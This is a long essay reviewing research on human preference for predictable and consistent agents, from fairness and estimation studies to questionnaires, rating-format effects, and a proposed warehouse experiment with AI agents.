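*Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to six studies with 2,646 people. Some of the later comparisons left out the robbery. People judged a wrongdoer who acted for an unintelligible reason as less predictable and less moral than one who did the same thing for an unstated reason (abstract reprinted by Ethical Psychology, 2021). They also did so when they watched the act on video.

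In the last study, participants thought worse of someone who committed an immoral act in an unusual way than of someone who did it in a more common way. Self-protection explains this result less easily, because the victim may be no worse off. But a strange method could suggest that the attacker doesn't share other people's limits, which would be worth knowing about someone who lives nearby.

### A boss who is always unfair

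In *Is Consistently Unfair Better than Sporadically Fair*, Matta, Scott and colleagues (2017) measured how people's bodies reacted to inconsistent treatment. Students estimated 180 share prices and, after every 15 estimates, received a computer-generated message that they were told came from a supervisor in another room. The messages were always respectful for one group, always insulting for another, and alternately respectful and insulting for a third.

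The students measured their heart rates after each message. From the fourth message on, heart rates averaged 72.3 beats per minute with respectful messages, 72.4 with insults and 77.2 when the messages alternated. The last group therefore seemed to be under the most stress, although half of its messages were respectful.

These figures come from 161 of the 202 students. Matta and colleagues left out five who had taken too few measurements and 36 who had guessed that the supervisor was fictitious or said that they hadn't tried. When they put the 36 back in, the difference between the alternating group and each of the others was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

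The heart rates are also doubtful evidence of what people prefer. The insults alone had no effect on heart rate, which is odd if heart rate reflects how unpleasant the treatment was. Perhaps a change in tone made students more alert. Nobody asked the students which supervisor they would rather work for, but they rated the alternating one as fairer than the one who was always insulting (2.4 versus 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5).

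The alternating supervisor may not have been hard to predict. Kind and insulting messages strictly alternated, so a student who noticed the pattern could have foreseen the tone of every remaining message. But in a separate study of 99 people who imagined the same task, those who imagined alternating messages reported much more uncertainty about how fairly the supervisor was treating them. Their uncertainty may have come from the variation, whether or not they could have predicted it.

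Matta and colleagues also followed employees in their actual jobs. Those whose supervisors were less consistent in their fairness reported more stress, which in turn predicted more dissatisfaction and exhaustion. An employee who knows that the boss is always unpleasant can plan around it, by sending an email instead of knocking on the door or by looking for another job, whereas an employee with a moody boss has to keep checking the boss's mood. The employees with the best outcomes had consistently fair bosses, so the field study doesn't suggest that people would give up kindness for consistency if they could have both.

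### Consistency as a sign of skill

In Falk and Zimmermann's work on consistency and skill, people had money at stake when they chose a consistent person. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), an earlier version of the research, describes the experiment in detail. Students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another student, the principal, then chose one of two estimators to make a third estimate, and earned up to €10 depending on its accuracy. The principal knew only how far apart each estimator's first two answers had been.

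Of the 32 principals, 75% chose the more consistent estimator. This revealed preference was reasonable, because consistency was the only information they had about skill, and two answers to the same question can't both be right if they are far apart. The principals never had to give up an estimator they knew to be better in order to get a more consistent one.

Rewarding consistency made it a less useful sign of accuracy. In a control group with no principals to impress, an estimator's answers differed by 53.8 on average, and more consistent people tended to be more accurate. Among estimators who hoped a principal would choose them, the average difference fell to 17.3, and consistency no longer reliably predicted accuracy. Poor estimators had apparently learned to look like good ones by repeating their first answer, so principals who chose the most consistent person could no longer rely on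 getting a more accurate one.

In another experiment, the wish to appear consistent made people less accurate. Participants estimated how many peas were in a bowl and earned more for accuracy. Some told the experimenter their estimate before learning the average guess of an earlier group, which was 2,615 (the true number was 3,000). They used this hint less than participants who hadn't already given an estimate, and earned less as a result. A person who rewards advisers for sticking to their views may therefore get worse advice.

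Li (2003) shows with a mathematical model that a change of mind can even be a sign of high ability. If capable advisers learn faster than average ones, their later reports will improve more and will sometimes contradict their earlier ones. An average adviser who wants to seem capable may defend an early report despite new evidence against it. An employer who understands this should sometimes prefer the less consistent adviser, though the model doesn't show whether employers actually do.

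### When people prefer surprise

People do not always value foresight for its own sake. Someone who has recorded a football match usually asks friends not to give away the score, even though hearing it would be free and would end the uncertainty at once. The same person might pay to see lottery cards a few seconds early.

The difference may be whether people have something to enjoy while they wait for the result. People record a match to watch it, and knowing the score would spoil that. The lottery offered nothing to enjoy except the result. The Psychologist suggests that fiction is similar to the match, since readers keep going partly because they don't know whether a character is good or bad. In real life, people need to find out whether someone is an ally or a threat, but a reader can enjoy the same doubt because the character can't hurt them.

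People may also value variety when they make choices. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* cites research in which participants wanted to keep more possibilities open as well as earn as much as they could. Turpin acknowledged to Kara-Yakoubian that studies of characters who decide whether to kill may not apply to good deeds. A friend who gives presents unexpectedly isn't obviously worse than one who gives them on schedule.

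The people who liked a humanoid robot more when it made mistakes fit this pattern, because its mistakes were harmless. People may still want predictability for its own sake, but that desire would have to be weaker than the pleasure of surprise in a football match.

### From shocks and lotteries to artificial agents

The results on shocks are most relevant to machines that can hurt people. If Seligman was right, a worker beside an industrial robot should care more about a light that reliably shows when the arm will stay still than about a display of the arm's exact path. With such a light, the worker could feel comfortable even if the robot moved quite unpredictably the rest of the time. People who use a chatbot have little reason to feel this kind of fear, unless the chatbot can also send emails or delete files.

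In the lottery experiments, participants paid to learn early whether they had won, even though they couldn't use the information. This is the best evidence that people will pay for foresight they can't use. It suggests that people might also want early news of whether an AI agent will succeed. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay to know the agent's next step, because participants were paying to learn an outcome rather than what someone was about to do.

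Findings about how people judge human partners may apply least to AI agents. People worry that an unpredictable person will betray them, but many may not think of a robot as having motives for betrayal. The study of transparency in robots, for example, found no significant effect of predictability on moral trust. Predictability could matter more to moral trust in an agent that negotiates or handles money for its user, because disloyalty is a more natural worry there.

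The evidence on consistency and skill is easier to transfer to AI, because people already seem to infer skill from consistency in machines. Parents who saw a chatbot make a strange error thought less of its ability than those who saw it make an understandable one. Falk and Zimmermann's estimators also suggest that if raters reward an AI system for giving the same answer twice, training could teach it to repeat its first answer, right or wrong. Its consistency would then be a weaker sign of skill.

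An experimenter could adapt the lottery design to test the terminal-value explanation with an AI agent. Participants would watch the agent play a game, unable to help or stop it, and would receive a prize if it won. They could pay a few cents to see the result in advance, or to see the agent's next five moves, chosen to reveal nothing about the result. Those who paid only for the result would want the same thing as the participants in Melbourne. If people also paid for the moves, and kept paying after many rounds, that would be much better evidence that they value predictable actions for their own sake.

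## Studies of how predictability and preference are measured

The rats in the shock experiments pressed levers, whereas most people in the experiments with AI answered questions. People's apparent preference for predictable agents could therefore be an artifact of how researchers asked the questions. How likely this is depends on what predictability ratings measure and how easily stated preferences change with the question.

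### A questionnaire for perceived predictability

Schuff and colleagues measure how predictable a system feels by asking people how much they agree with six statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and averaging the answers.

| Statement, slightly reworded | Aspect |
|---|---|
| The system behaves predictably | Overall predictability |
| I can tell how it will probably respond | Overall predictability |
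| I have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour | Enough experience |
| I know from past responses how it will probably respond | Enough experience |
| I can tell why it makes its decisions | Consistency |
| Its behaviour follows a consistent pattern | Consistency |

The researchers began by asking 20 online workers what it meant to understand an AI system, and most brought up predictability unprompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict one. Their answers suggested that a system can be hard to predict because a person has seen too little of it or because it is partly random. More experience helps only with the first problem, since even someone who knows everything about a die can't predict the next roll.

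Not everyone wanted as much predictability as possible. One worker thought AI should be "just unpredictable enough", and some associated slight unpredictability with a more powerful system. Elsewhere, people have taken consistency as a sign of skill, so the same person might see predictability as a sign of either high or low ability, depending on the task.

The researchers wrote 60 statements based on these answers and their own theory. Six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity, and 40 remained after some rewriting. Then 25 online workers answered the statements, put them in their own words and explained their answers, after which 12 remained. The researchers chose the final six after a study with 200 people.

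In that study, an imaginary program sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Each person saw one of five sets of examples, predicted the class of three shapes and rated the statements. The program with plentiful, consistent examples scored about two points higher than the most erratic one, so the ratings do reflect differences in predictability. But ratings of the three aspects correlated at about 0.9, which means people hardly distinguished between them. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the person needs more practice or the system is too random for practice to help.

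### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

A second study, also with 200 people, used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive. Participants saw 20 classifications, half of them wrong, and then predicted how the program would classify new sentences.

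Some participants also saw which words had influenced each judgement, either highlighted in a heatmap or shown in a bar chart. Both formats contained the same information, but people felt better able to predict the program with the heatmap, so the explanation's appearance may have mattered more than its content. Compared with no explanation, the heatmap raised the score by 0.22 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.06), and the bar chart didn't raise it at all. Neither format made people reliably more accurate.

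For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Each level of noise reduced the accuracy of people's predictions by roughly 15 percentage points but had no detectable effect on how predictable the program felt. Across all 200 people, the correlation between how predictable the program felt and how accurately they predicted it was 0.05, so one accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

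Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own understanding of the reviews. A person who can easily tell that a review is negative may feel able to predict what the program will do, even if they know little about it. Since the program misjudged half of the test sentences, someone who always predicted the correct mood would have been right only half the time. Participants had no such understanding of the coloured shapes to rely on, which may be why the ratings worked better there. If so, ratings could be least reliable for chatbots, because users nearly always have their own idea of a sensible answer.

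The evidence that noise left the feeling unchanged is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model adjusted for scores on a related questionnaire that also asks about predictability and correlated with the new scale at 0.86. If noise had lowered both scores, this adjustment would have hidden much of the drop. The simple correlation of 0.05 doesn't have this problem. However, the adjusted model found that people who felt better able to predict were moderately more accurate, so the feeling may be somewhat informative after adjusting for other differences between people.

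In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. This is likely because people who noticed its mistakes would trust it less and predict it better. If the program had usually been right, people who trusted it more might have predicted it better. Heatmaps lowered trust compared with bar charts, even though they made the program feel more predictable.

### What a single rating can show

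Many experiments with AI agents measure predictability with a single rating. In the kitchen game, for example, participants rated how predictable their partner was on one 21-step scale. With only one question, researchers can't check whether a person's answers are consistent or whether people understood the question as intended. While Schuff and colleagues were developing their scale, some people said they felt neutral about a statement but chose 5 out of 7, which can look like mild approval, so the researchers labelled every point in words.

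A longer questionnaire can measure a feeling precisely even when the feeling is wrong. In the study with restaurant reviews, answers to the six statements agreed well with one another (a reliability of 0.87) but were almost unrelated to how well people could predict the program.

Suppose people rate agent A as more predictable than agent B and also prefer A. They may have predicted A's actions better, or a clearer display may have made A feel predictable. They may also have liked A for another reason and rated it highly on everything, as in the tea shop, where people claimed to have expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. To test how well people can predict an agent, researchers can pause it and ask them what it will do next. In the landing game, this test showed a difference in how well people predicted the AI and the human, although they thought they had predicted both about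 equally well.

### Preferring the tool that works less well

Preference and performance can also diverge for reasons other than predictability. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI assistant that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. For half of the meals it listed the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four meals it had classed as similar.

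Of the 65 people who used both versions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. But when the assistant was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with that version, compared with 63% with the version that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Overall, people were only slightly less accurate with the version they preferred. When the assistant was right, they answered correctly 81% of the time with the ingredients and 78% with the similar meals, a difference that could have been chance. With an assistant that is right three times out of four, the overall figures come to about 73% and 74%. If it were wrong half the time and people reacted in the same way, using the preferred version would lower their accuracy by about six percentage points.

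The researchers suspect that people accepted the recommendation because checking the ingredients took too much effort. People may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of competence. Effort can also lead people to underestimate a benefit. Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less.

Schuff and colleagues also cite the finding that people preferred an input method that was up to 20% slower, a preference they showed in a choice made while working. The 20% limit measures how much speed people would give up for predictability, and most studies of predictable agents don't measure such a trade-off.

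*Evaluating the human interface of a data entry system* (MacLean, Barnard and Wilson, 1985) compared the time each method took with the method users chose, and concluded that users were not good at optimising for speed. *A comparison between performance and preference trade-offs in a data entry task* (MacLean, Barnard and Wilson, 1985) warned designers that judging a system by time alone could create hidden problems with user acceptance. The lost seconds look like a mistake under the first interpretation, but the second allows that users may have got something in return, such as less effort. A choice of a slower but more predictable agent can be interpreted in the same two ways unless the experimenter makes sure that people know how much slower it is.

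### Seeing agents together or one at a time

People weigh qualities differently when they can compare options side by side. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students how much they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written 10 programs in KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70.

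*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered, on average, $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. The difference in the group that saw both could have been due to chance, but the reversal between the two formats was clear.

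Hsee attributes the reversal to how easy each quality is to judge on its own. The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot until they saw the two numbers together. An experiment with CD players supports this explanation. People who saw one player at a time would pay more for the one that held more discs ($256) than for the one with better sound ($212), because the figure for sound distortion meant little to them. People who were told the usual range of that figure would pay more for the player with better sound, whether they saw one player or both.

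The same could happen with AI agents. People can easily notice a sudden, odd move when they see only one agent, but a score of 17 may mean little to them without another agent's score. Rating agents one at a time might therefore exaggerate how much people care about predictability compared with skill. It can also hide a preference for an agent that is only slightly easier to read. In the tea shop, ratings of the predictable and legible motions didn't differ reliably, but most people preferred the legible one when asked to compare them.

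Most robot experiments fall between the two formats, because participants try one agent after another and can remember the earlier ones. Telling participants the usual range of scores would make skill easier to judge in any format.

The format can also affect whether people prefer predictable outcomes. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated gambles separately preferred those with more variable payoffs, whether they chose a gamble to play or set a selling price. Using only this format would have suggested that people like uncertain results.

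### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

Developers collect some preference labels as ratings of individual answers and others as choices between answers. An experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, reviewed by Hsee and colleagues, suggests that the two methods can favour different answers. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the larger but unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

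Something similar could happen when people judge AI answers. A rater who sees only one answer may notice a strange phrase but miss a gap in the argument that would be obvious beside a more complete answer. Ratings of single answers would then favour familiar wording, while rankings would favour completeness. The experiment with the neighbours concerned money, so we can't use it to estimate how large this effect is for AI answers. The format probably doesn't fully explain the preference for typical text, though, because Zhang, Yu and their co-workers found signs of that preference both in helpfulness ratings and in labels recording which of two answers won.

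### Questions that draw attention to predictability

Buçinca and colleagues ran another version of the meal experiment in which 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the assistant would decide. Of these, 62% preferred the assistant that showed similar meals, which had been less popular when people judged the meals themselves. People predicted both assistants' decisions correctly 64% of the time, so a difference in predictability doesn't explain the preference. They found the explanations with similar meals less demanding, which mattered more when the task forced them to study the explanations.

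Asking people to predict an agent's behavior can change which agent they like, even if it doesn't change how well they predict. Asking them to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people did the original task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the assistant that showed similar meals.

A questionnaire can also count predictability as part of the quality that predictability is supposed to explain, as in two of the Hanabi studies. Attig and colleagues based their cooperation scale on eight traits of a good partner, including reliability, which they define partly as being predictable.

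### Short trials and choices without stakes

A person who tries a new keyboard layout for 20 minutes will probably prefer the old one, even if the new one would be faster after a month. Similarly, in a short trial, temporary difficulty with an unfamiliar agent can look like dislike. A trial may also end before people get bored with an agent that always does the same thing.

It also matters when people rate a system. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (2000) compares ratings given while using a system with ratings given afterwards. It suggests that the later ratings may capture a lasting impression of the system but predict performance poorly. In a game with an AI partner, one baffling move near the end could affect the rating of the whole session.

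When nothing depends on a choice, people can also express an attitude they wouldn't act on. Many of the parents in the study by Dreyfuss and Raux chose a link to the chatbot, but very few then used it. In the analysis of 163 studies of AI and human judgement, people were likewise more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Neither result isolates the effect of stakes, because clicking a link and using a chatbot also differ in effort. In a direct test, researchers would offer the same two agents to a paid group and an unpaid group and ask both groups the same question.

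### Where choices and ratings agree

Artifacts can't explain all of these preferences, because some also appear when people act or have money at stake. In the kitchen game, most participants chose the adjustable partner for a round that paid a bonus for each dish, and they had also rated that partner as more enjoyable. Students whose pay depended on an estimator's accuracy mostly chose the more consistent one. Participants in the lottery experiments gave up part of their winnings for early news, without rating anything.

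Ratings often agree with performance. Nielsen and Levy's meta-analysis of usability studies, cited by Schuff and colleagues, found that people generally preferred the systems they did better with, though there were clear exceptions. In the robot experiments, people usually coordinated faster with the robot behavior they said they preferred.

However, agreement between a rating and a paid choice doesn't prove that people wanted predictability. A heatmap could make an agent feel more predictable than it is, leading people to rate it higher and choose it for the next paid round. Their choice would be sincere but based on a mistaken belief.

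The evidence for format effects is also limited. The students in Hsee's study imagined hiring a programmer for a language they had never heard of, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. If comparison matters mainly when people don't know what a good value is, its effect should shrink as they gain experience. Someone who has worked with agents for months knows roughly how many mistakes to expect from a good one. Measurement artifacts therefore explain small differences in ratings after a 20-minute session more convincingly than they explain choices that experienced people keep paying for.

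### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the three explanations together, an experimenter has to change how predictable an agent is without changing how good it is. This is possible in a simulated warehouse, where an agent carrying a parcel three blocks east and three blocks north through a grid of aisles can take any of 20 equally short routes. One agent would always go east first, so a person who knew the destination could soon foresee every turn. Another would pick a route at random each time but deliver the parcel just as quickly. The experimenter could then make either agent faster or slower without changing how it chose its routes.

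In some rounds, participants would drive a cart through the same aisles as the agent and lose time whenever it blocked them. In others, they would work on a separate floor and earn money from the agent's deliveries while watching it on a screen, unable to act on their predictions. Both agents would occasionally drop parcels, at the same rate, and each drop would cost the participant either one cent or one dollar, to vary the risk. Only some participants would see the accident records.

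Participants would work with both agents for several weeks, then repeatedly choose one for the next paid hour, with the predictable agent slower by 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The slowdown at which a person switched to the other agent would measure how much speed they would give up for predictability. Grudin and MacLean (1984) proposed a related method for ordinary software in *Adapting A Psychophysical Method To Measure Performance And Preference Tradeoffs*. They borrowed it from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive differences in physical properties such as brightness or weight.

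When participants share the aisles with the agent, their earnings depend on how often they get blocked as well as on the agent's speed. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour with the random agent. A predictable agent that is 5% slower costs them 50 cents an hour, but if they also avoid enough blockages to earn another 80 cents, they end up 30 cents ahead. Choosing the predictable agent then lowers their earnings only if it is more than 8% slower. The experimenter would therefore have to measure what each person earned with each agent and show them the figures, so that nobody chose the lower-earning agent by mistake. Seeing the figures would also give people less reason to treat predictability as a sign of skill.

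To test for artifacts, half of the participants would answer questions about predictability before they chose, and the other half would never hear the word. Some would choose between the agents side by side, while others would accept or refuse one at a time. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Why people favour the predictable agent | They work on a separate floor | Accidents cost more | They see equal accident records | The questions or format change |
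|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value predictability for its own sake | They still pay for it | They pay about the same | They still pay for it | They still pay for it |
| It helps them coordinate | They stop paying | They pay about the same | They still pay in shared aisles | They still pay in shared aisles |
| They take it as a sign of safety | They still pay if accidents are costly | They pay more | They stop paying | They still pay if accidents are costly |
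| The preference is an artifact | They pay little once the questions are neutral | No consistent change | No consistent change | The preference shrinks or reverses |

A separate group would have to guess the agents' next turns to check that the agents differed in predictability. If the main participants did the guessing, it could change their preferences, as it did with the meals.

A third agent could vary its routes but show each one in advance. People who want to know what will happen next should like it about as much as the agent that always goes east first. If they still paid more for the agent with the fixed habit, the reason would probably be familiarity or a liking for order.

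Some people might keep paying on the separate floor out of habit, so the experimenter would check whether the price they accepted fell over the weeks. Even a steady price wouldn't rule out a habit that takes years to fade.

Detecting small differences would also require many participants. If people's switching points typically varied by 10 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 3 points between two separate groups would take about 175 people in each. The study would need fewer people if everyone worked in every condition, and Grudin and MacLean recommend comparisons within the same person partly because they also reveal individual differences. But people who began in the shared aisles might remain cautious on the separate floor, so the study would have to vary the order of conditions and analyze each person's first condition separately.
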